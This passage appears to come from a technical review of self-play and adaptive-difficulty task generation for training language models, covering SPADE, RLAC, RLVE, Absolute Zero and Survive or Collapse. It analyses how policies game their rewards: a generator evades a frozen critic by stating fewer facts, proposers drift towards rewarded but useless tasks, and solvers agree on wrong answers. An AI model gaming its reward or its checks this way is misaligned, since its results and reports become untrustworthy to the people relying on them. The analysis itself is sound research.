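with the target α set to 0.5. The constant β controls how sharply the reward falls away from the target. The table uses β = 10 for illustration and compares the result with three other rewards: the difficulty reward in *Tool-R0*, the 4*p*(1 − *p*) rule that some search studies use, and the purely adversarial reward in Search Self-play.

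| Solve rate *p* | *GenEnv*, β = 10 | *Tool-R0* | 4*p*(1 − *p*) | 1 − *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.1 |

Only the adversarial reward is highest for an impossible task. The other three favour tasks that GRPO can learn from, though the *GenEnv* formula still gives the same small reward for impossible tasks as for tasks the agent always solves.

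The reward formula may matter less than a filter that runs before it. The simulator learns by imitating its own earlier tasks, each weighted by *e*^*R*, but only those from batches with a solve rate within 0.1 of the target. With β = 10, the rewards of those batches all lie between 0.90 and 1, so their weights differ by at most about 10%. In effect, the simulator learns to write more tasks like those the agent solved 40–60% of the time.

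A solve rate measured from a few attempts is noisy. Guo and colleagues prove that the reward will nevertheless rank two kinds of task correctly, given enough attempts. If their true solve rates lie at distances Δ₁ < Δ₂ from the target, and the agent attempts each kind at least *n* times, the probability of ranking them wrongly is at most

$$4\exp\left(-\tfrac{2}{9}(\Delta_2-\Delta_1)^2 n\right)$$

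The bound is loose. If one kind of task is exactly on target and another is 0.2 away, the bound requires about 500 attempts at each to guarantee that the reward ranks them correctly 95% of the time. The theorem shows that the reward favors the kind of task closer to the target when there are enough attempts, but it doesn't show that a few attempts are enough.

During training, the agent's success rate on simulated tasks rose from 13.8% to roughly 40–60% and stayed there for most of the run. Its answers grew 49% longer by the sixth epoch, which Guo and colleagues take as a sign of harder tasks. Answer length is a rough proxy for difficulty, since reinforcement learning can lengthen answers even when tasks stay the same.

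### Static data with uneven task counts

Guo and colleagues compared their method with several fixed sources of tasks on a validation set from BFCL, a function-calling benchmark. The agent scored 0.458 when trained with the learning simulator and 0.438 when trained on a static dataset of 1,777 examples that the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro helped write.

They describe this as better performance with 3.3 times less data, but that figure counts only the 544 original examples on the simulator's side. The frozen simulator wrote four new variations of each example in every epoch, or as many as 21,760 tasks over ten epochs. If the learning simulator wrote at the same rate, its agent trained on far more synthetic tasks than the agent that used Gemini's.

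Another static version used 3,264 examples, including variations that the simulator generated before training began. Its agent was trained with PPO instead of GRPO, so both the training algorithm and the data differed.

The frozen simulator is the best control because it generates fresh tasks throughout training but never learns. The learning simulator beat it by 12.3%. If that figure is relative, the frozen version would have scored about 0.41. Both versions appear to generate the same number of tasks, though training the simulator takes extra compute. On this evidence, fresh tasks from a frozen 7-billion-parameter model were no better than a much smaller static set from a stronger generator.

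### When the proposer's reward falls

*Heterogeneous Co-Evolution Learning for Tool-Efficient Search Agents with Zero Labels* compared the 4*p*(1 − *p*) reward with the adversarial reward. The solver attempted each question five times. The table shows the outcomes of the proposer's valid questions and the solver's average score on seven benchmarks.

| Outcome | 4*p*(1 − *p*) | 1 − *p* |
|---|---|---|
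| Some attempts right, some wrong | 21.6% | 12.8% |
| All wrong | 43.8% | 84.0% |
| All right | 34.6% | 3.2% |
| Solver's average score | 37.6 | 36.0 |

The solver failed every attempt at 84% of the adversarial proposer's questions, as the proposer's reward encouraged. The solver's score fell surprisingly little, by 1.6 points. Even with the better reward, only 21.6% of tasks were informative, whereas the share would be 94% if every question had a true solve rate of one half.

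The study's reward curves also show that a proposer's reward can fall without the proposer getting worse. The proposer's reward rose early in training and then gradually fell to a stable positive level, while the solver's reward stayed high. The share of questions with mixed results held steady over training.

These observations are consistent because the proposer's reward for a question can fall while the question still provides a training signal. For example, if the solver goes from answering a question correctly three times in five to four times in five, the proposer's reward for it drops from 0.96 to 0.64. Developers need to track the share of informative tasks alongside the reward to tell this harmless decline from a real failure.

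This study also helps with a problem left over from Search Self-play, where the gain from a learning proposer could have come from extra search practice. Here the proposer and solver are separate models, so practice at writing questions can't improve the solver directly. Compared with a frozen proposer, a learning one raised the solver's average score from 33.7 to 38.2. Averaging the individual benchmark scores by question type gives a gain of 1.3 points on single-hop questions (48.2 to 49.5) and 6.9 on multi-hop ones (22.8 to 29.7). A learning proposer therefore keeps its multi-hop advantage even when extra search practice can't explain it.

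However, besides changing how well the tasks fit the solver, training the proposer raised the share of valid questions from 27.6% to 42.4%, and the share of valid questions needing more than one step from 28% to 45%. A frozen proposer that already wrote valid multi-step questions might have closed much of the gap.

### Environments written as programs

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has a model write whole environments instead of single questions. Each environment is a Python program that sets up a situation, responds to the agent's actions and awards a score. The same model also acts as the agent.

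A target solve rate can't distinguish a task that is too hard for now from one that is impossible, since the agent fails every time at both. The designer in *SPADE* therefore writes a hint for each environment, and the agent plays both with and without it. The difference in average score is an estimate of regret, meaning how much better the agent could have done:

$$r_D = \bar r_{\text{with hint}} - \bar r_{\text{without hint}}$$

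In one game about probing a fibre, the agent averaged 0 without the hint and 1 with it, so the game was solvable. In an impossible game, it would score 0 both ways. The measure depends on hints that help without giving the solution away, but this hint revealed the probing pattern almost outright. Regret makes up 40% of the designer's reward. The other 60% depends on the agent's win rate without the hint and is highest when that rate is between 0.4 and 0.6.

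Liu and colleagues compared the method with two fixed sources of environments. The first was a set of environments that the same model wrote before training. The second was the RLVE collection, a fixed set of puzzles with its own rules for raising their difficulty. The table shows averages over eight held-out benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | Self-written fixed set | RLVE | *SPADE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
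| Qwen3-4B | 38.9 | 39.9 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.8 | 51.0 | 53.8 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 50.2 | 51.4 | 53.0 | 58.3 |

The self-written set is the closest of these to a frozen designer, and it added little more than a point at any size. But a frozen designer that kept writing new environments could do better than a finite set. Liu and colleagues also report that the full method beat versions without adaptation.

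All three methods trained for 400 iterations, but neither tasks nor compute was matched. The designer replaced its 24 games every four iterations, or about 2,400 games in a run, whereas RLVE has 400 kinds of puzzle that each generate endless problems. *SPADE* also uses extra compute to write games and to play each one 16 times with the hint, in addition to the 64 plays without it.

The 30-billion-parameter model shows something like the overfitting that Lu and colleagues described in search. Four of the eight benchmarks are puzzle categories resembling the training games, and the other four test mathematics, science and coding. RLVE training raised the puzzle average from 38.3 to 46.3 but lowered the non-puzzle average from 62.2 to 59.8. *SPADE* raised both, to 51.5 and 65.1. The two smaller models don't show this pattern. RLVE training improved their non-puzzle averages by about two points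 and beat *SPADE* on competition mathematics.

Liu and colleagues attributed the variety of the games to the documents that the designer reads in every round, which are sampled from a large collection of human writing. On a scale where 1 means that all games are different, the full method scored 0.68. A version that kept the documents but had no designer training or memory of past games scored 0.70, while removing the documents lowered the score to 0.04. Learning did help the designer aim at the right difficulty.

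They applied the same method to tool use, where the 30-billion-parameter model improved from 62.0 to 75.9 on ACEBench-Agent and from 49.0 to 54.7 on multi-turn BFCL. They compared the trained model only with the untrained one and with scores from other papers, so these results provide little evidence about whether the designer needs to learn.

### Critics that look for one mistake

A critic can also set the challenge by choosing which part of an agent's work to check. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to write biographies or code. For each biography, a critic picked one claim that was likely to be false, and for each program, one input that was likely to make it fail. A separate validator then checked the claim against Wikipedia or ran the program on that input. The critic won if the error was real, and the generator won otherwise.

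In one published example, a function meant to resize a drawing canvas also erased the existing picture. The untrained critic tested an empty canvas and missed the bug, which the trained critic exposed by testing a filled one.

Wu and colleagues froze the critic and kept training the generator to isolate the effect of the critic's learning. The table shows results for eight-sentence biographies that Qwen3-4B wrote about held-out people.

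| Critic | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 |
| Frozen | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 |
| Learning | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 |

In training, the generator's success rose quickly to about 0.81 against the frozen critic, compared with about 0.6 against the learning critic. Wu and colleagues conclude that the generator had learned to evade the frozen critic's fixed behavior. Yet on held-out biographies, the generator trained against the frozen critic was at least as accurate as the one trained against the learning critic. The difference of 0.008 in the last column is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.016 across repeated runs of the full method.

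With the frozen critic, the generator avoided errors partly by stating fewer facts, and it ended up with fewer correct facts than before training. The learning critic led to 3.8 more correct facts per biography and 1.1 more incorrect ones. That is a better result for a reader who wants an informative biography, but it makes little difference to one who cares only about accuracy.

In the coding experiment, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the learning critic's share stayed above 39%. The fall is good evidence that the generator was adapting to the frozen critic. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the model solved 150 (91.5%) before training, 151 (92.1%) after training with the frozen critic and 153 (93.3%) after training with the learning critic. The two-problem difference between the critics is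 weak evidence that adapting to the frozen critic harmed the model's coding.

Freezing the critic was the only stated change, so the two versions should have had the same writing or coding tasks. They used different amounts of compute, because training the critic requires proposing and checking several possible errors per output.

The wider comparison between *RLAC* and other methods was deliberately unequal. *RLAC* used 2,000 coding problems and 192,000 test runs, while a rival method that ran every available test used about 22,000 problems and 7.86 million runs. *RLAC* still averaged 56.6 across coding benchmarks, compared with 55.9 for the rival method. This shows that targeted checking can greatly reduce verification, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of a learning critic.

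### Harder bugs for a test writer

*ATGen* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reversed these roles and trained the tester. Given a programming problem and a faulty program, a model writes a test consisting of an input and the output a correct program should produce. The test succeeds if the expected output is right and the faulty program produces a different one.

Li and colleagues argue that a fixed collection of bugs limits what the tester can learn, so their adversary supplies harder ones. When the tester catches a bug, GPT-4o-mini writes several new solutions to the same problem, and the method looks for one that passes the tester's latest test but fails the full set of human-written tests. That program replaces the old one in training.

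GPT-4o-mini is frozen, so this is not strictly co-evolving training. The bugs get harder through selection, much as one frozen attacker in OpenAI's prompt-injection experiment tried several attacks before submitting one. The comparison therefore tests whether adaptive tasks help, not whether the model writing them has to learn. The table shows how often, in percent, the 7-billion-parameter tester wrote a successful test.

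| Training | All bugs | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 19.8 | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| Fixed bugs | 34.0 | 47.9 | 35.9 | 18.4 |
| Harder bugs when the tester succeeds | 37.0 | 51.2 | 38.8 | 21.1 |

Training on fixed bugs produced 19.7 of the 22.6 points of improvement. The remaining three points equal 27 of the 911 test cases and could be due to chance. The adversary helped about equally at all three difficulty levels, with a gain of eight cases on the hard bugs. If fixed bugs had limited how difficult training could get, the adversary should have helped most with the hard ones.

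The evidence is better that the adversary increases the share of tests with a correct expected output, which rose by 2.5, 1.2 and 5.7 points under three training configurations. The share of inputs capable of exposing the bug rose slightly in two configurations and fell slightly in the third.

More pressure had mixed effects on the tester. Allowing 30 attempts instead of 10 to find a harder bug raised the proportion of replaced programs only from 17.1% to 23.7%. The tester then chose slightly more revealing inputs, but the share of correct expected outputs fell from 74.1% to 70.7%. Unusual inputs are good at exposing bugs, but their correct outputs are harder to work out.

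Both versions started from the same 16,822 pairs of problems and faulty programs. The adversarial version used more distinct programs in total, and it needed extra compute to sample and run them.

### Reusing bugs from earlier rounds

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), researchers at Meta let one model both plant bugs in real software projects and repair them. Failed repairs become new and more complicated bugs for the model to fix. Full self-play gave better results than training the model only to repair bugs planted in earlier rounds of self-play.

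This comes close to a control that Search Self-play lacked, in which a trained proposer that has stopped adapting supplies the tasks. It suggests that good tasks become less useful when they no longer change with the solver. But the repair-only model also stopped practising how to plant bugs, which may teach a model how software fails. By design, only the self-play model kept receiving new bugs, so the number of distinct bugs differed too. A run that added new bugs from a frozen copy of the trained proposer would separate the effect of adapting tasks to the solver from the effect of supplying new ones.

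## Puzzles whose difficulty is raised by rule, without an adversary

A task generator that learns can help a solver by making tasks harder as the solver improves and by getting better at writing them. RLVE (Zeng et al., released November 2025, presented at ICML 2026) keeps only the rising difficulty. Ordinary programs write the puzzles and check the answers, and a simple rule makes the puzzles harder when the model does well. This falls between fixed-opponent and co-evolving training, because the tasks change but the programs that generate them don't learn.

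Zeng and colleagues built 400 kinds of puzzle, which they call environments. The model might have to sort a list, fill in a Sudoku, find an integral or trace a path that visits every point of a network once. It must work without running code, even though a sorting program would sort a list better than a language model, because the aim is to practise the reasoning.

### How the level rises

Each environment has a difficulty level *d*, a whole number that starts at zero and has no upper limit. In sorting, the list has about 3 × 1.1^*d* numbers. The model makes 16 attempts at each problem. Once it has made at least 128 attempts at the current top level, the top level rises by one if at least 90% of them were correct. The count then restarts from zero, whether or not the level rose.

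New problems come in equal shares from a sliding window of at most four levels, so level 0 drops out when the top level reaches 4.

| Top level | Levels in use | Length of lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 0–3 | 3–4 |
| 4 | 1–4 | 3–4 |
| 10 | 7–10 | 6–8 |
| 20 | 17–20 | 15–20 |

A 90% solve rate is late to raise the difficulty, because a task is most likely to be informative when the model solves it about half the time. Making 16 attempts partly makes up for this, since at that rate about 81% of groups of 16 contain a failure, compared with 41% of groups of five. Sorting also gives partial credit: a list with *x* of its *N* numbers in the right place earns (*x*/*N*)^10, or 0.11 for eight out of ten, so rewards can differ even when every attempt fails.

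If attempts are independent, a model with a true solve rate of 85% would pass about one check in twenty by luck. The difficulty level would then stay raised, because the rule never lowers it.

### Three static ranges

Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base separately on sorting and on multiplication, where higher levels mean more digits. They compared the rule with three static ranges of levels: 0 to 1, 0 to 20 and 0 to 100. By the formula above, the longest lists to sort in these ranges have about 3, 20 and 41,000 numbers.

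On the easiest range, the share of informative tasks eventually fell to zero because the model had mastered every problem, and learning stopped. On the widest range, the share stayed above zero but far below that of the adaptive run, because few problems were at a useful level. Many sorting problems were impossible because, above level 83, the sorted list would not fit into the 8,192 tokens the model could write, even at one token per number.

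The researchers tested the models on 4,000 new problems of the kind they had practised, from levels 0 to 19, and on 2,500 problems from 50 environments new to all of them. Adaptive training did better on both tests than training on the easiest or widest range of levels. On the first test, it matched or beat training on levels 0 to 20, even though that range almost exactly matches the levels tested.

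Zeng and colleagues report that training stalled on the easiest range, but they don't report a fall in held-out accuracy in any of these runs. Their set-up gives little reason to expect one. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups with uniform rewards and draws more problems until the batch is full. They also left out the drift penalty, so nothing changes the model once every group is uniform. In Search Self-play's solver-only run, by contrast, some groups still provided a training signal while test scores fell. RLVE's programs also check every answer, so wrong answer keys are a much less likely source of harm.

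### Finding harder problems without a known order

Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, ran a more controlled test of adaptive difficulty. Their puzzle generators have several settings, and nobody needs to know in advance which combinations are harder. In one task, the model calculates the exact probability of a dice roll's outcome, and the settings include the number of dice and the number of faces.

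The method keeps a pool of settings and scores each one by the average score of its problems. A problem scores zero if the model never solves it and one minus its solve rate otherwise, so one success in eight attempts scores 0.875. Training favours the settings with high averages. The method finds new settings by trying random ones and by making small changes to those already in the pool, mostly those whose problems the model solves some of the time.

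The table shows Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on dice problems after 500 steps, averaged over four training runs. The test used combinations of settings that did not appear in training.

| Source of problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| New settings at random from the starting range | 23.4 |
| Fixed pool, all settings equally likely | 31.9 |
| Fixed pool, favouring high-scoring settings | 31.2 |
| Growing pool, random additions only | 33.5 |
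| Growing pool, small changes only | 62.5 |
| Full method | 71.8 |

The fixed-pool runs improved for 100 to 200 steps and then, again, levelled off rather than declined. Choosing cleverly among fixed settings didn't help, and neither did an endless supply of new problems from the starting range. The model needed problems slightly harder than those it was already learning from. Since every run used the same generator, the gain comes from how the method chose difficulty. The test contained only dice problems, so the experiment didn't measure transfer to other kinds of problems.

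### Many environments at once

A developer could tune a static difficulty range by hand for one kind of puzzle, but Zeng and colleagues argue that this is infeasible for hundreds of kinds because a level means something different in each. Going from level 1 to level 2 adds less than one number to a sorting list but raises the largest possible Sudoku from 9 × 9 to 16 × 16.

They trained four models jointly on 256 environments, with a separate difficulty window for each environment. By step 400, the top levels ranged from 0 to 12. They then trained the same models with a static range of 0 to 20 in every environment. The static range covered every level the adaptive runs reached, but it consistently gave worse results.

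This is partly because the static range was badly matched to the models. In an environment where a model reached only level 3, 17 of the 21 static levels were higher than that. The test problems from unseen environments come only from levels 0 to 4, while about three-quarters of the static training problems come from higher levels. A better control would give each environment its own fixed range, ending at the level the adaptive run reached there. That would separate the benefit of changing the difficulty during training from the benefit of setting it at roughly the right level.

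### Variety apart from difficulty

Zeng and colleagues also varied the number of environments while keeping the rule and training set-up the same. The smallest collection contained only multiplication. The next added division, a number game and sorting, and larger ones had 16 and 256 environments. All four models did better on the 50 unseen environments as the collection grew. The number and difficulty of the problems can't explain the gain, since multiplication alone has no limit on either.

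Some of the unseen environments closely resemble environments in the largest collection. For example, the test includes finding a minimum spanning tree (the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a network), and the 256 training environments include counting such trees. A larger collection is more likely to contain a near match, which may account for some of the gain.

Standard benchmarks avoid most of that problem. In *SCALER*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained two models on collections of 8, 64, 512 and 2,739 environments and tested them on five benchmarks, three of them in mathematics. Scores rose with the number of environments. In the smaller collections, the difficulty kept rising throughout training, but the models still finished with lower scores.

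The pattern also holds when a model designs the tasks. When Liu and colleagues limited the designer in *SPADE* to two categories of skill instead of six, the 30-billion-parameter model's best average over eight benchmarks fell from 58.3 to 53.7. Matching difficulty to the solver can therefore maintain the training signal while the solver still learns too narrow a set of skills.

### A model that had stopped improving

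The developers of ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small reasoning model, trained it with reinforcement learning on about 136,000 problems for more than 20,000 GPU-hours, until its performance levelled off. Zeng and colleagues then trained it further on all 400 environments, and its average score on six mathematics, coding and logic benchmarks rose by 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU-hours. When another team continued training it on the old dataset, the average rose by only 0.49 points in 3,600 GPU-hours.

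The model could evidently still improve, but it had little left to learn from the old dataset. The two runs differ both in their tasks and in whether the difficulty adapts, so new puzzles at a static difficulty might have produced much of the same gain. Zeng and colleagues trained this model on 256 environments with a static difficulty range, but they compared that run with the adaptive one on unseen puzzles, not on the six benchmarks.

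They also compared RLVE with DeepMath-103K, a static set of about 103,000 mathematics problems. Both runs used the same training set-up and started from OpenThinker3-1.5B, which had not been trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning. RLVE finished about two points ahead on the six benchmarks. It led on coding, logic and two of the mathematics tests, and did about as well on the AIME competition problems. This comparison matches compute more closely, but the two runs still trained on different tasks.

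Xu and colleagues found that adaptive puzzles had a less consistent advantage over good static problems, at least on tests that lean towards mathematics. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 53.52 when trained on RLVE's adaptive puzzles and 51.08 when trained on the static dataset DeepMath-103K. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored higher with DeepMath-103K, at 39.07 compared with 37.80 for RLVE.

### Puzzles built by hand or by machine

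Zeng and colleagues wrote their environments by hand after trying to have leading language models do it. The models had trouble writing unambiguous instructions, generators that reliably produced valid and varied problems, and checkers that could handle every form of answer. They also rarely found ways to make checking easier than solving. The hand-written integration environment does this by picking a function, differentiating it and giving the model the derivative to integrate. The program can then check the answer by differentiating it. Writing environments by hand also avoids the faulty tasks that a learning proposer can write, so no validity filter is needed during training.

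Xu and colleagues automated much of this work by starting from programming-contest problems that people had written and solved. A language model wrote a generator for each problem. The researchers then checked that several independent solutions agreed on the answers and that the answers varied enough. They obtained 2,739 environments from 4,973 suitable problems.

One of their published examples suggests the caution about automation is justified. In the contest problem, the solver reverses the signs of numbers at the start and end of a list to get the largest possible total. The generator shown with it draws only positive numbers, so the best choice is to reverse nothing, and the puzzle becomes plain addition. Independent solutions would still agree and the totals would still vary, so both checks could miss this flaw. The generator also draws distinct numbers from 1 to 99, so it can't fill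 the lists of up to 318 numbers that the top levels require.

Their difficulty rule works in both directions:

$$d_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\left(d_t + \beta(\mathrm{acc}_t - \tau),\ 0,\ D\right)$$

Here acc is the model's latest accuracy in the environment, τ is the target accuracy, β sets the size of the adjustment and *D* is the highest level. "Clip" keeps the result between 0 and *D*. If the model loses the ability to solve a kind of puzzle, the level comes back down. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) classes RLVE as mainly raising difficulty and this method as adjusting difficulty to keep accuracy near a target.

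Xu and colleagues also keep only 64 environments active at a time. They retire one when its level has stopped rising over the last ten steps, or when the model has failed every attempt or stayed at the top level for five steps. Retired environments go back into the pool and may become active again later. Replacing the difficulty rule with random levels lowered accuracy, as did removing retirement. The random-level test supports adaptive difficulty more directly than RLVE's benchmark comparisons do, because the environments stayed the same.

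The full method averaged 40.18 on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, compared with 37.80 for RLVE, and 54.25 on the 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 53.52 for RLVE. These leads are uncertain because changing only how soon the method retires failed or mastered environments moved the smaller model's average between 38.12 and 40.18, a range nearly as large as its lead over RLVE.

### The rule against a learned designer

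*SPADE* directly compares RLVE with a designer that learns. Liu and colleagues label RLVE a fixed environment, but they ran it with its official difficulty rule. The learned designer's lead was widest on the largest model. The table breaks down that model's scores and adds a static pool of games that GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, wrote before training.

| Benchmark | Untrained | RLVE | GPT-5.5 pool | Learned designer |
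|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 61.5 | 56.9 | 59.9 | 62.8 |
| AIME 2026 | 73.5 | 69.8 | 72.8 | 74.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 70.4 | 69.8 | 74.2 | 75.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 43.2 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 47.3 |
| Four puzzle categories | 38.3 | 46.3 | 43.6 | 51.5 |
| All eight | 50.2 | 53.0 | 53.0 | 58.3 |

After RLVE training, this model scored about four points lower on each AIME competition mathematics set than it had before. Raising the difficulty therefore doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its skills outside the puzzles. The two smaller models had no such drop.

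One possible reason is that the rule raises difficulty slowly when many environments share a run. In Zeng and colleagues' set-up, each step starts with 384 problems, about one for each of 400 environments. Only a quarter of these are at the top level once the window is full, so an environment needs roughly 33 steps to collect 128 attempts at that level. Even a model that never failed would reach only about level 13 in 400 steps, unless DAPO's extra sampling sped up the rise. A strong model could therefore spend much of its training on puzzles that are too easy.

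At its best checkpoint, the static GPT-5.5 pool matched RLVE's average without adapting. Its scores peaked near step 175 and then declined, while the learned designer's model stayed strong late in training. The static pool's rise and fall is closer to the one in Search Self-play than to anything Zeng and colleagues report.

The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the designer's learning, because the designer can also invent new kinds of game, while RLVE can only adjust the puzzles it has. Restricting the designer to two skills lowered its score by 4.6 points, almost all of its lead over RLVE, so variety could account for much of the difference. A cleaner test would have a learned proposer choose difficulty levels for the same 400 environments.

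### Tasks without a difficulty setting

RLVE depends on a reliable order of difficulty. Zeng and colleagues designed each environment so that anyone who can solve its harder problems can also solve its easier ones. For example, a model that can sort eleven numbers can sort ten, because it can add a smaller number to the list, sort all eleven and remove the added number. They see no equally clear order in creative writing or open-ended research, where a program also can't check the result, and they leave difficulty control there as an open problem. Faro and colleagues' method doesn't need a known order, but it does need a problem generator with adjustable settings.

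When a task has no such settings, a method has to rewrite the task itself to change its difficulty. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) describes a Bash file-handling task with an estimated solve rate of 74.7% for one model. The harder version added nested folders, unusual file names and file locking, and had a projected solve rate of 49.7%. *SETA* (2026) also chooses changes to suit the model's ability, in its case for command-line tasks. Each rewrite can break the task or miss the intended difficulty, so these methods need checks that aren't needed when a sorting puzzle is only given a longer list.

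Web design has the further problem that no single program can judge quality. *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses measurements to define increasing levels of difficulty and combines several automatic signals of quality. Only signals validated against expert judgements count towards the reward.

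## When co-evolving training collapses or stagnates

A proposer that learns can drift towards tasks that earn it a reward but teach the solver nothing, or teach it something false, whereas a hand-written puzzle generator keeps producing sound puzzles however long training lasts. Several groups have studied this drift with small programming tasks, because a computer can find the right answer by running the program.

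### A model that sets its own programming tasks

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one model to write and solve such tasks without any human-written problems. Each task combines a program, an input and the resulting output, and hides one of the three from the solver. For example, if a program doubles a number and adds one, an input of 3 gives 7. The solver might have to predict the 7, find an input that produces it, or write the program from a short description and a few examples. In the last case, the program is tested on examples the solver hasn't seen, so one that merely lists the given examples will fail.

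The proposer writes the program and the input, and Python supplies the output. A task enters training only if the program runs without error, avoids a list of risky software packages and gives the same output twice in a row. The proposer earns one minus the solver's solve rate, or nothing if the solver always succeeds or always fails. A proposal that fails the checks costs it a point. (The question writer in Search Self-play collapsed under a penalty a tenth that size. Zhao and colleagues subtract the average reward for each role and type of task, which Lu and colleagues did not do for their proposer, and that may explain the difference.)

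Training this way raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. Most of the gain was in mathematics, which this training did not include.

It is less clear how much the proposer's learning contributes. With the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, the average rose from 39.8 to 46.8 when both roles learned and to 45.4 when only the solver did. *CompassPlay* (2026) repeats the comparison with the coder model. On coding, training both roles gave 56.9 and training only the solver gave 55.0. On mathematics, the scores were 47.7 and 48.0. Neither experiment tests a frozen proposer, because both roles share one set of weights, so the proposer changes whenever the solver learns.

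### Seven runs with and without a filter

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of this kind of training keep it stable. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to write Python programs and predict their outputs, varying three factors.

The first was the validity filter, which they call the data gate. It admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, or, when switched off, any response in a readable format. The solver's reward was based on either the true output or agreement, meaning the share of the 16 attempts that gave the same answer. The proposer's reward was always one minus the solve rate, but the researchers measured the solve rate against either the true output or the output the proposer had claimed.

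The table shows accuracy on held-out tasks of the same kind, in Python and in a small artificial language that the researchers built as a control.

| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Filter | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| True outputs | True outputs | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True outputs | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Claimed outputs | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
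| True outputs | True outputs | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Claimed outputs | True outputs | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True outputs | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Claimed outputs | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Every Python run with the filter learned, even the one in which neither reward used the true output. When the filter was removed, all the Python runs ended below 1%, including the one in which both rewards used true outputs, and scores for predicting inputs and writing code also collapsed. Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter matters more for stability than the reward does. They report one result per combination and omit one of the eight combinations (a filter, a solver checked against the truth and a proposer that relies on its own claims), but chance is unlikely to explain a gap between 67% and 0.7%.

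With the filter on, cutting the link between the solver's reward and the truth lowered performance by only about four points. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) therefore overstates the reward's role when it describes collapse as the default if either the filter or the reward's link to reality fails.

### When agreement replaces truth

Suppose ten of the 16 attempts give the same wrong answer and the other six give the right one. Under the agreement reward, each wrong answer earns 10/16, or 0.625, and each right one earns 0.375. The group's mean is 0.53, so GRPO makes the wrong answer more likely and the right one less likely. Once all 16 attempts agree, every advantage is zero, so the reward can no longer correct the mistake.

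Pu and colleagues measured the damage as the difference between the agreement reward and true accuracy. In both unfiltered Python runs with an agreement reward, the difference came close to its maximum of 1 within about 200 steps, which means the solver's answers matched each other almost perfectly but were almost always wrong. With the filter on, the difference stayed near zero.

The filter helps even though it doesn't show the solver which answers are right. One likely reason is that when a program has a single definite output, attempts that work it out properly will agree on the right answer. If a program crashes or its output varies, attempts can agree only on some stock reply. Pu and colleagues found that the solver ended up getting more reward on bad tasks than on sound ones, because agreement is easiest to reach on bad tasks.

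### Programs with no single correct output

The unfiltered runs that checked the solver against true outputs failed for a different reason. Their proposers wrote programs whose printed output depended on incidental details, such as the order in which Python lists a set's members. Running such a program again can give a different "true" answer, so the reward is close to noise.

To test whether Python was responsible, the researchers built a small language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. With *x* = 2 and *y* = 1, for example, MAX(ADD(*x*, *y*), NEG(*x*)) gives 3. Every valid expression has exactly one answer, and the language was new to the model.

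Here, unfiltered runs that checked the solver against true outputs stayed near the untrained score of 0.53, while those that rewarded agreement fell to 0.38 and 0.18. Collapse through agreement therefore doesn't depend on Python's quirks, although collapse with a truth-checked solver seems to depend on them.

The small-language test has 150 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 0.04. The fall to 0.18 is far too large to be noise, but the filtered runs' rise to between 0.60 and 0.63 could be partly chance. Pu and colleagues call the filter redundant in this language when the solver's reward uses true outputs. The filter wasn't needed to prevent collapse in that case, but it may still have helped the model learn, because the run with true outputs for both roles ended at 0.61 with the filter and 0.50 without it.

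Noise also can't fully explain the Python results. An uninformative reward should have left accuracy near 0.14, but accuracy fell to 0.002 and 0.006. The model probably learned something harmful from the bad programs, perhaps a stock answer that suited many of them, but Pu and colleagues don't identify what it was.

### Why true answers can speed the collapse

In the unfiltered Python runs with an agreement reward, training collapsed faster when the proposer had access to true outputs than when it relied on its own claims. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They explain that a proposer with true outputs writes clean, well-structured programs, and that the solver quickly reaches agreement on them, whether or not the agreed answer is right.

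The reward formula may be another cause. If all the solver's attempts agree on a wrong answer, the solve rate against the true output is zero and the proposer gets the full reward. The proposer is then rewarded most for tasks that strengthen the solver's agreement on wrong answers. *Absolute Zero*'s rule, which gives the proposer no reward for a task the solver never gets right, would remove that incentive.

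The evidence for the paradox is one pair of Python runs that both ended near zero. In the small language, the run that used true outputs for the proposer finished higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.18. With the filter on, the same pair of rewards reached 0.67 in Python, so access to true answers does not cause this harm when the tasks are sound.

### Letting some bad programs through

Pu and colleagues next let a set share of failing programs through the filter to test how much leakage there could be without training collapsing. Neither role's reward used true outputs in these runs.

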